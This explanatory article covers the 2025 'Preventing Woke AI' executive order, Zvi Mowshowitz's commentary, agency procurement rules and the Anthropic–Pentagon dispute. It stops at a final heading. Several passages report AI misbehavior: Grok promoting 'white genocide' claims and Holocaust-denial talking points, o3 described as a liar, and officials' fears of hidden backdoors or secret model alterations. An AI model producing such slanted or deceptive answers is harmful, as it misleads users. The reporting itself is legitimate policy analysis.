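# Zvi Mowshowitz on the 2025 "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" order

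## What does the order require, and what did Mowshowitz write about it?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It allows US federal agencies to buy only large language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not push an ideology. A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to a user's request (the prompt). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. The order places no duty on private buyers or on developers that sell nothing to the government.

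Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, published a detailed analysis of the order within days. He writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which he says usually has five posts a week, including a long survey of the week's AI news. He tries to avoid heavily political topics, which he thinks bring "more heat than light". He usually goes through policy documents provision by provision, summarizing each one and then giving his opinion.

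Mowshowitz also thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI more capable than humans, built with anything like present techniques, would end in human extinction. Mowshowitz wrote in his *Book Review* that he would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agreed. He treats political slant in chatbots as a small matter by comparison.

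### From the Action Plan to the order

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House released America's AI Action Plan, a policy document on speeding up AI development, building data centers and power supply, and dealing with other countries on AI. Its section titled "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values" makes three recommendations. First, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks. Second, the government should contract only with developers of frontier (the most capable) language models "who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias," according to the copy kept by a public archive of AI policy, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Third,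 a center within NIST should test leading Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

The plan does not define "top-down". The term most naturally refers to bias that a developer puts into a model on purpose, rather than bias that the model absorbs from its training text.

*President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, by lawyers at the firm Latham & Watkins, describes the plan as a set of non-binding recommendations and contrasts it with three executive orders that Trump signed in parallel, which do bind federal agencies. Two of the orders deal with permits for data centers and exports of American AI. The third, on "woke AI", restricts the buying of "biased" models, and so turns the plan's one sentence of advice on procurement into a rule. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts, in *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025), likewise pairs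 that sentence with the order.

The plan's requirement applies to the developer, who must keep its "systems" free of bias. The order applies the requirement to the product instead, so agencies may "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" the two principles. Under that wording, a company could sell the government a model that meets the principles and offer the public a different one.

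### How a model comes by its opinions

Much of the order depends on what a developer does to a model deliberately. Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of websites, books and other writing. It picks up grammar, facts and the attitudes common in that writing, without anyone choosing them one by one.

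The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further, for instance on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, until it behaves like an assistant with a certain tone and limits. The developer can teach the model at this stage to refuse some requests, or to lay out several positions on abortion when asked about it.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a customer who builds a product on the model, places before the user's first message. It involves no training, and users often never see it. A tax agency might use one to restrict its chatbot to questions about tax forms.

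In AI research, *alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Developers routinely use post-training and system prompts to do this, which is why a purchasing rule about bias affects alignment.

### The purpose section and its definition of DEI

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, is less than three pages long. In Section 1, which sets out the order's purpose, Trump writes that Americans will need reliable answers from AI and that ideological agendas in a model can distort those answers. He singles out DEI as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI."

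He then spells out what DEI means "in the AI context":

- suppressing or distorting factual information about race or sex;
- manipulating how the races or sexes appear in what a model produces;
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex.

The item on concepts lists ideas, while the other items describe conduct. The order doesn't specify when a model has "incorporated" an idea. A model that can fairly explain critical race theory to a student who asks has presumably not incorporated it, but readers have to infer that.

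Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for his campaigns against critical race theory and DEI, wrote that he had given "some minor input" on how to define "woke AI" for the order. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that when colleagues asked him for a definition, he told them the only person to call was Rufo. Mowshowitz reprinted both posts in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025).

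Section 1 cites three incidents as evidence, without naming any model or company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

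Two of those three complaints are about images, but the order's binding rules apply to LLMs, which Section 2 defines as models that generate "natural-language responses to user prompts". That definition excludes systems that only generate images. Under the order, the White House budget office specifies what agencies should consider before applying the principles to anything other than an LLM.

In Section 1, Trump also writes that the federal government should be "hesitant" to regulate how privately sold AI models work, but that it has a duty not to buy models that put an ideological agenda ahead of accuracy. He presents the order as building on one from his first term, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, on trustworthy AI in government.

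### The two principles

Section 3, the core of the order, requires the heads of agencies (the executive and military departments, independent establishments and wholly owned government corporations) to buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

*Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants factual information or analysis. The model must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The wording has no political content of its own, so both a model that makes up court cases and one that rewrites history fail the standard.

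The order defines *ideological neutrality* in two sentences, one about models and one about their developers. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily access them.

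The word "intentionally" seems to exempt any slant that a model picks up in pre-training without its developer wanting it. The sentence about the model has no such word, although "manipulate" also suggests purpose. An official who wanted to hold a vendor responsible for an accidental slant would therefore have to rely on that sentence, and the vendor could dispute that reading. Under the exceptions, someone who asks for an opinion piece against tariffs has prompted a partisan judgment, so the model may give one. A developer may apparently also build in a judgment of its own, provided that users can easily find out about it.

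The neutrality principle gives DEI as its only example of a dogma, but the definitions in Section 2 do not include DEI. The order describes what DEI means only in Section 1, its purpose section. An official applying the principle will therefore probably turn to that section, which is the most political part of the document.

### What the budget office had to write

In Section 4, Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 120 days to issue guidance to agencies on applying the principles. OMB had to consult the government's procurement policy chief, the head of the General Services Administration and the director of the White House science office. The deadline was November 20, 2025. OMB issued its guidance, Memorandum M-26-04, three weeks late, on December 11.

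Trump also specified much of what the guidance had to contain, and most of those instructions favor the vendor. The most consequential one required OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications (documents that describe how the developer wants the model to behave), evaluations (test results) or other relevant documents. Where practicable, agencies should not demand a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that closed developers guard as trade secrets. In practice, a vendor that has made an ideological choice can comply by disclosing the documents that show it.

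OMB also had to "account for technical limitations", a concession to the fact that no developer can guarantee that a language model's output will always be true. The guidance had to avoid "over-prescription" and leave vendors room to comply in different ways. It had to list factors for agencies to weigh in deciding whether to apply the principles to models they build themselves and to AI other than LLMs. It also had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, and Trump left the extent of those exceptions to OMB. Under federal law, national security systems are, roughly, those used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, and those that handle classified information.

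### Contract terms, termination and costs

Agencies enforce the order through contracts. Every federal contract for an LLM that an agency signs after the OMB guidance must require the model to comply with the two principles and specify what happens if it does not.

Under the second term, a vendor in breach first gets a "reasonable period to cure", or fix, the problem. If it doesn't, and the agency ends the contract for noncompliance, the agency charges the vendor the decommissioning costs. The order does not define or cap those costs, or set the length of the cure period. Decommissioning ordinarily means taking a system out of service. For a model integrated into an agency's software, that could involve removing the model, moving data and testing a replacement. The bill might be close to nothing for a chatbot that staff open in a browser, but it could be large for a model built into a benefits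 system, and the vendor would have no way of knowing the amount when it signed.

Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts, but only "to the extent practicable" and as those contracts already allow. Each agency also had until March 11, 2026, 90 days after the December 11 guidance, to adopt procedures for checking that the models it buys comply.

Section 5 contains the usual closing provisions of an executive order, including one that the order creates no right any party can enforce in court against the government. An advocacy group therefore cannot sue under the order to stop an agency from buying a model the group considers "woke", nor can a developer sue under it to get a contract for a model the developer considers neutral. Agencies and the officials above them are responsible for enforcing the order.

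### Mowshowitz's two texts

Mowshowitz published his main review, "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good", in late July 2025, no earlier than July 24, since he quotes a statement by Democrats in Congress about the orders "announced yesterday". He went through the plan heading by heading, discussed each executive order where it was relevant, and left other people's reactions to a second part. He wrote that he did his "absolute best" to ignore the political potshots and look at the proposals. In the section on free speech, he welcomed the changes to NIST's guide and the tests of Chinese models, though he wished the tests would cover more than Party talking points. The procurement sentence worried him, so he turned to the text of the order to find out what the White House meant by it.

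Mowshowitz wrote that the order looked "pretty reasonable" as written and that he did not expect it to change what agencies buy. He added that people should watch how officials interpret it, especially how they define "truth".

Readers who objected to the review said little about the procurement sentence. The longest complaint in the comments on the forum copy of *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* was that the plan as a whole called for a reckless race toward more powerful AI and that Mowshowitz had praised it anyway. That critic graded the plan heading by heading, mostly "bad" or "very bad", and marked the section with the procurement sentence "irrelevant". Mowshowitz conceded that he should have emphasized more how terrible he found the plan's rhetoric.

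He did so in a follow-up, "The Week in AI Governance", around the start of August 2025. He called the administration's focus on "woke AI" a distraction that could have been much worse. He still thought the drafters had worded the order to make compliance easy, but the administration's actions elsewhere had made him warier than he had been a week earlier.

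## Why did Mowshowitz expect little practical effect, and was he right?

Mowshowitz expected little effect because he thought almost any vendor could satisfy the order without changing its model. As of early December 2026, no agency is publicly known to have refused or dropped a model under the order. But agencies have written new terms into their AI contracts, and some of those terms require more of vendors than he thought the order did.

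### Why compliance looked easy

When Mowshowitz read the Action Plan, he feared that the White House would impose its own idea of "unbiased" on AI developers, much as he thought the Biden administration had done from the other side. He was reassured that the order applied only to federal procurement, which he called "a clear limiting principle". Even a procurement order could have been broader. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, recalled in a Lawfare discussion that before Trump signed the order, some people feared agencies would refuse to buy from a company because of any model it made, including those for the public.

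Mowshowitz also liked that the order requires agencies to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda, but doesn't require them to show that a model is fair to every side. A fairness requirement would make someone decide how much of each viewpoint belongs in an answer, whereas under a prohibition an official has to find a distortion before objecting to a model.

He did see a problem in the neutrality principle. He wrote that almost every model ends up roughly center-left and modestly libertarian because they all learn from the same internet and the same reality. If the government bans developers from deliberately shifting a model's politics, it will get models with that lean. He doubted that the White House had thought this through.

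Mowshowitz thought the order hardly mattered, since "complying with this is really easy." He pointed out that it told OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, and asked, "So that's it then, at least as written?" He read the truth-seeking principle as a test of reliability, and joked that it amounted to "don't hire o3 the Lying Liar". OpenAI had released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, that April. He wrote that he would find it mostly hilarious if agencies rejected o3 as too unreliable.

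Mowshowitz concluded, "In practice I do not expect this to result in any change in procurement." He thought he could be wrong if the administration issued another order, or if officials clearly overreached, for example by treating the contested claims in the order's purpose section as truths that a model must repeat.

The argument about disclosure has a gap. According to the Federal Register text, disclosure satisfies the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". The order separately requires models to be neutral tools that do not manipulate their answers, and it does not provide for vendors to meet that requirement through disclosure. A vendor could disclose everything and still face an official who thinks its model manipulates answers.

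Mowshowitz also left out the order's enforcement terms. He quoted three of its five instructions to OMB but did not mention termination, the cure period or the decommissioning costs. These terms make a disagreement with an agency expensive, so a cautious vendor might change its model to avoid one, even though the principles themselves are no harder to meet.

### What OMB told agencies to ask for

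OMB's guidance came close to what Mowshowitz had expected. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI", so the memo names no particular dogma. Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
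- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Large developers generally have the first three already. The system prompt is not among the four.

An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use warrants it, and Vought suggested that chatbots serving the public might warrant it. The agency can request the system prompt, a description of what the vendor's filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that compare a model's answers to the same question about opposing political figures or positions. It can also ask which training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government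 other than the US federal one, which would include European and California law.

Vought told agencies to make these requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so failing to meet them can justify ending the contract. He tied termination to a vendor's refusal to correct a problem the agency has identified, so a single slanted answer should not lead to termination. By the March 11 deadline, agencies also had to set up a process for their own staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

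Some critics thought this was too lenient. Merve Hickok (2026), who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards. She noted that the card for Grok 4.1, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, did not contain the word "bias". She also complained that user feedback mostly goes to the vendor, which decides what to do about it. The staff reporting process partly addresses that complaint, but it doesn't help members of the public who get a bad answer from an agency's chatbot.

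### Selling a chatbot to an agency

Suppose a company sells the Department of Education a chatbot that answers the public's questions about student loans. It runs on the same model as the company's consumer product, with a system prompt that limits it to loans. In post-training, the company taught the model to lay out several positions when asked about a political controversy, and to use whatever pronouns a person asks for.

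To meet the memo's minimum requirements, the company sends the department its use policy, model card and a user guide, all of which it has probably already published, and sets up an email address for complaints. Because the chatbot serves the public, the department also asks for the system prompt and the results of paired-prompt tests. The company supplies them, along with its document describing how the model should behave, which includes the rule on pronouns.

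Compliance here is as easy as Mowshowitz described. The company does not have to retrain the model, change its training data, hand over its weights or alter the consumer product. Even if the rule on pronouns counts as an ideological judgment, the company has disclosed it, and users can read about it if the company publishes the document.

If an official decides that the rule itself makes the model manipulate its answers in favor of a dogma, the department can ask for a correction. The company can then change the rule for this customer, perhaps with a line in the system prompt, or argue that disclosure was enough. If it refuses to change anything, it risks losing the contract and having to pay for decommissioning. Neither the order nor the memo settles who would be right in such a dispute.

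### The Energy Department went further

An agency can also write a contract that requires more than disclosure. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, includes a clause for AI contracts requiring that the model's default answers not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias and verify compliance again every year. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense, which may mean adjusting the model. A contractor that doesn't fix it in time can lose payment for the affected work and get a poor mark on its performance record.

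This wording omits the order's limiting word, "intentionally". The department's clause separately forbids deliberate partisan framing, but its rule on default answers has no such limit, so it appears to cover a slant that the model picked up from its training text. If Mowshowitz was right that nearly every model leans center-left for that reason, nearly every model could breach the clause, and a contractor would have to deliberately shift its model's answers to comply.

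For now, the clause applies only where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying, and it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories. The department promised further guidance on those contracts.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiates contracts that many agencies use, so its terms matter more than any single department's. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on March 6 and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI systems followed the two principles, a fairly soft standard. But the draft also banned contractors from deliberately encoding partisan judgments, without the order's exceptions for judgments that users ask for or can readily see.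 The ban therefore lacked the disclosure route that Mowshowitz relied on, although contractors still had to supply documents on request.

The March draft also contained a demand that is not in the order. It gave the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA specified that the ban did not require a vendor to retrain its model, so it would mainly have affected limits that a vendor can lift without training, such as filters, system prompt instructions and use policies. For example, a vendor whose policy forbade writing political propaganda would have had to allow it for lawful government work.

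GSA also reserved the right to test systems at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. The tests could look for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the draft did not define. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that officials might treat a company's testing for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, as prohibited ideological content.

After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a new version on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that GSA had removed the "any lawful purpose" license and the ban on refusals. They judged the new draft stricter only in its rules on bias. GSA had dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. It had also replaced the reference to DEI with a general ban on manipulation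 that favors ideological dogma. The text in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026) bars contractors from embedding partisan judgments through means that include the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and system prompts.

No developer can ensure that every answer a language model gives is neutral, and many federal contractors don't develop the models they sell. K. Sophie Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the clause had drawn more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Palantir, which sells software to the government for running other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors'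 association, wrote that firms in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

Civil-society groups were more worried about politics. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other organizations asked GSA to remove the principles from the clause. They argued that nobody had explained how to measure "objectivity" or "ideological neutrality", so officials running their own tests could decide for themselves which models passed. Developers might then adjust their models to suit whichever administration was in power.

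GSA largely gave way in the final text, which it issued at the end of September and which took effect on October 19. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when it answers factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final text drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The remaining requirements are close to the truth-seeking principle alone, which Mowshowitz had read as a test of reliability.

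But GSA kept considerable power over vendors. It can still test models for unsolicited ideological content, and it can now suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor resolved the problem. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. GSA did cap decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the value of the affected order, so vendors can now estimate a cost the executive order left unspecified.

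GSA adopted the text as a "class deviation", a change to its own buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley wrote in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add it on November 6 to its schedule contracts, the standing contracts from which many agencies order. Where the clause applies, it overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service.

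Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, asked about the removal of the principles. She thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", but added that GSA could do only so much while the order remained in force. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected "significantly fewer harmful effects" than from the earlier drafts, though he thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors over content they disliked. The Alliance for Digital Innovation,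 an industry group, welcomed many improvements but still saw terms that could keep technology companies out of the federal market.

### Has any model lost a contract?

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in late March 2026 that the administration had not yet imposed any. The reporting on the GSA clause in August and October mentions no refusal or termination under the order either. The government did remove Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from federal contracts, but in a separate dispute over limits on military use of its models. Agencies don't routinely publish their tests of models, so an agency could have passed over a vendor without anyone outside noticing.

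The clearest test so far involved Grok. Hickok's organization and other groups told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing answers in which it promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. When asked about Grok and antisemitic conspiracy theories, Kratsios said such behavior would fall under the procurement restrictions. Yet the government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people.

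Mowshowitz has been right about which models the government buys, but only partly for the reason he gave. He expected vendors to comply easily. But the groups complaining about Grok argued that it did not comply at all, and Grok kept its contracts because nobody enforced the order against it. The GSA clause became mild only after two rounds of objections to drafts that were tougher than the order in important respects. His prediction fails if "any change in procurement" includes paperwork and contract terms, since vendors now have to supply documents and can lose a contract on new grounds.

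Neither of the failures he described has clearly happened. Trump issued another executive order on AI in December 2025, but Mowshowitz described it in *AI #147*, his newsletter's weekly roundup, as an attempt to block state AI laws, not a change to procurement. The ban on refusals in GSA's March draft looked more like the overreach he had warned of, but GSA withdrew it before it took effect.

Many of the big contracts also predate the OMB memo. In September 2025, for example, xAI signed an 18-month deal to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, and that deal would run until about March 2027. Under the memo, agencies should add the new terms to an existing contract before using any option to extend it, and must include the terms in any new contract.

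## Could the order politicize what models say?

An official could use the order to favor models that share the administration's views, because the order does not define "truth" or "dogma". As of early December 2026, no agency has publicly done so. The administration did cut off the developer Anthropic, which Trump called "woke", but it used other legal powers. That dispute was over how the military may use a model, not over the model's answers.

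### Each party's idea of neutral

Mowshowitz supported removing the government's rules on bias but objected to replacing them with new ones. In his July review, he wrote that "requiring your particular version of lack of bias" was a mistake, citing the Biden administration as his example. He thought the Action Plan's sentence on procurement risked being "the same thing Biden did only in reverse". He also thought that if both parties insist on their own idea of an unbiased model, probably no developer could satisfy both.

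He didn't specify which Biden policies he meant. President Biden told agencies in his 2023 AI order to guard against algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of their race, sex or similar traits. Those instructions mostly concerned decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a benefit, so they are only loosely parallel to a rule about chatbots' politics.

His argument doesn't depend on the parallel. A president can rewrite an executive order with a signature, so Trump's successor could keep the purchasing rule and replace DEI with a different dogma. Suppose someone asks an agency's chatbot whether systemic racism explains differences in prison sentences. A Democratic official might object if the answer leaves systemic racism out, and a Republican official might object if it treats systemic racism as established, since Section 1 of the order lists it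 among the concepts that make up DEI. The chatbot could report the measured differences and the dispute over their causes, but the two officials might still disagree about how much weight each explanation deserves.

### Reading "truth" through Section 1

Mowshowitz took his warning about the order's purpose section (Section 1) from an online exchange. Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, had called the order's core language reasonable. Nick Moran replied that Section 1 treats "transgenderism" as a defining element of DEI, and asked what truthfulness would then require of a model asked about the concept.

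Arnold answered that stretching "truthfulness" to cover that would be "a major overreach by the gov", and that OMB should make clear the word means something narrower. Arnold disagreed with Section 1 and conceded "some risk truthfulness is used expansively". Mowshowitz wrote that "we should start to worry" if officials started making such arguments.

An official could overreach by calling an accurate answer untruthful. Suppose a veteran asks a Department of Veterans Affairs chatbot what "transgender" means, and it replies that the word describes people whose gender identity differs from their sex at birth. The reply accurately describes how people use the word. But the official could argue that it is untruthful because it incorporates a concept on Section 1's list, and Section 1 treats DEI as a distortion of the facts.

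The truth-seeking principle would give this official more power than the neutrality principle would. It applies whether or not the developer intended the answer, and it makes no exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see. Disclosure wouldn't help the vendor either, since it covers only ideological judgments.

The vendor could reasonably reply that a purpose section can help explain an unclear term but doesn't ordinarily create duties, and that the principle requires only truthfulness, accuracy and candor about uncertainty. OMB's memo also doesn't name any dogma, which makes Section 1 somewhat harder to rely on.

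Some of the order's supporters described its reach more broadly than its text does. Sacks announced that "the federal government will not be buying WokeAI." Rufo wrote that he had helped identify DEI ideologies "within the operating constitutions of these systems". A vendor can disclose its model's constitution, among other specifications, to comply with the order, but doing so also gives officials a text to search for DEI.

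Mowshowitz replied that this depended on the meaning of "WokeAI". By some definitions none of the major models was woke, and by others all of them were, including Grok. He was happy to let Rufo and Sacks claim victory. But if the term is that flexible, an official can also choose which vendors to apply it to.

### The Democrats' objection and the case for the order

Democrats in Congress said the order and the administration's policies on "AI neutrality" were counterproductive and potentially dangerous. They supported "true AI neutrality", meaning models trained on facts and science, and argued that a fixation on "anti-woke" inputs could not be neutral. They wrote that the message to developers was to "align with Trump's ideology or pay the price." Mowshowitz thought it "highly reasonable to worry that this is indeed the intention". The statement also illustrates his point about reversal,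 since the Democrats have their own idea of true neutrality and might write it into a purchasing rule if they held the White House.

The best defense of the order is that the government, like any customer, may decide what it buys, and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers. The incidents in Section 1 also give some reason to object when developers build a slant into their products. By the time Mowshowitz wrote his follow-up a week later, Sacks was describing the order's aim as stopping companies from intentionally building DEI into their models. Mowshowitz wrote that this aim was fine and that he wouldn't want companies to build it in either.

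This defense works as long as officials look only for deliberate distortion. But Moran's question remains, because an official who sees an ordinary answer as a distortion can claim to be enforcing the same rule.

### Rhetoric and a television merger

The commenter who had graded the Action Plan heading by heading thought Mowshowitz was wrong to set the administration's rhetoric aside. Mowshowitz called him Oliver, and he is apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He argued that rhetoric matters more in a document like the plan than in a bill, because most of the plan's provisions are vague and officials will use its tone to interpret them. He added that officials can easily drop provisions that clash with the tone and add new ones that fit it.

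Mowshowitz first answered that readers must separate the rhetoric from the substance. After the two talked, he conceded the point about emphasis and said it also applied to the administration's overall path on AI, but he didn't withdraw his praise for the proposals. Another commenter urged him not to bother with the rhetoric, since plenty of people were already writing about it and his strength was policy detail.

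Habryka was mainly concerned with the plan's language about an AI race. But his argument also fits the order well, because the order's two principles are vague and its purpose section is openly political. So far, the agencies' purchasing rules are mostly evidence against his argument, since OMB and GSA both left out some of the order's most political wording.

In the follow-up, Mowshowitz gave more weight to who would apply the order. He saw "reason to worry" in the administration's treatment of CBS. The media company Skydance was buying the network's parent, Paramount, and needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters. Mowshowitz quoted a social media post claiming that Trump's FCC chair would install a "bias monitor" at CBS who would report directly to Trump. He asked readers to imagine the same headline about Kamala Harris, then one from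 2029 in which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez appoints the monitor, and then to imagine that the network was Fox.

The post was misleading because the ombudsman Skydance had promised the FCC would report to the president of the merged company, not the president of the United States. Still, Skydance needed the FCC's approval and had agreed to have the ombudsman review complaints of political bias in its news. An AI developer that depends on federal contracts could face similar pressure, whatever the wording of the order.

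### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most serious conflict between the administration and an AI developer began over contract terms. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025) had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth derided the two limits as "woke", according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026).

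On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Treasury, the State Department and others also cut ties. GSA and Anthropic had announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government the previous August,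 weeks after Trump signed the order on "woke AI".

#### The powers the government used

The government did not rely on the order. Trump's post cited no statute. The designation used two procurement laws:

- 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert them.
- 41 U.S.C. § 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order that identifies it as a basis for Hegseth's decision.

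The order would have been poorly suited to the purpose because it gives vendors time to fix a problem before an agency ends a contract, and it concerns a model's answers, which were not in dispute. Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

Some of the government's arguments resembled the order's. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, warned of a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". In court, the government said Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", which is close to what the neutrality principle forbids. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was its distrust of the company.

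#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws provide for different kinds of review. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled mostly for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited the attacks on the company's ideology and the timing, a day after Amodei's refusal. She also noted that, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael told Anthropic "we are very close here" on a new contract.

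The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin found that it hadn't proved this, because the limits had been in place for two years without any recorded concern about supply chain risk. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process and that the § 3252 designation was unlawful. But she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose another vendor.

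The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1 on September 25. It found "ample support" for the label, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the supply chain law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

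The government's supporters stress that the military must be able to rely on its suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to the appeals ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the ruling widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

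Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael has said Anthropic remains a designated supply chain risk despite Lin's judgment (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

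#### What Mowshowitz wrote about the dispute

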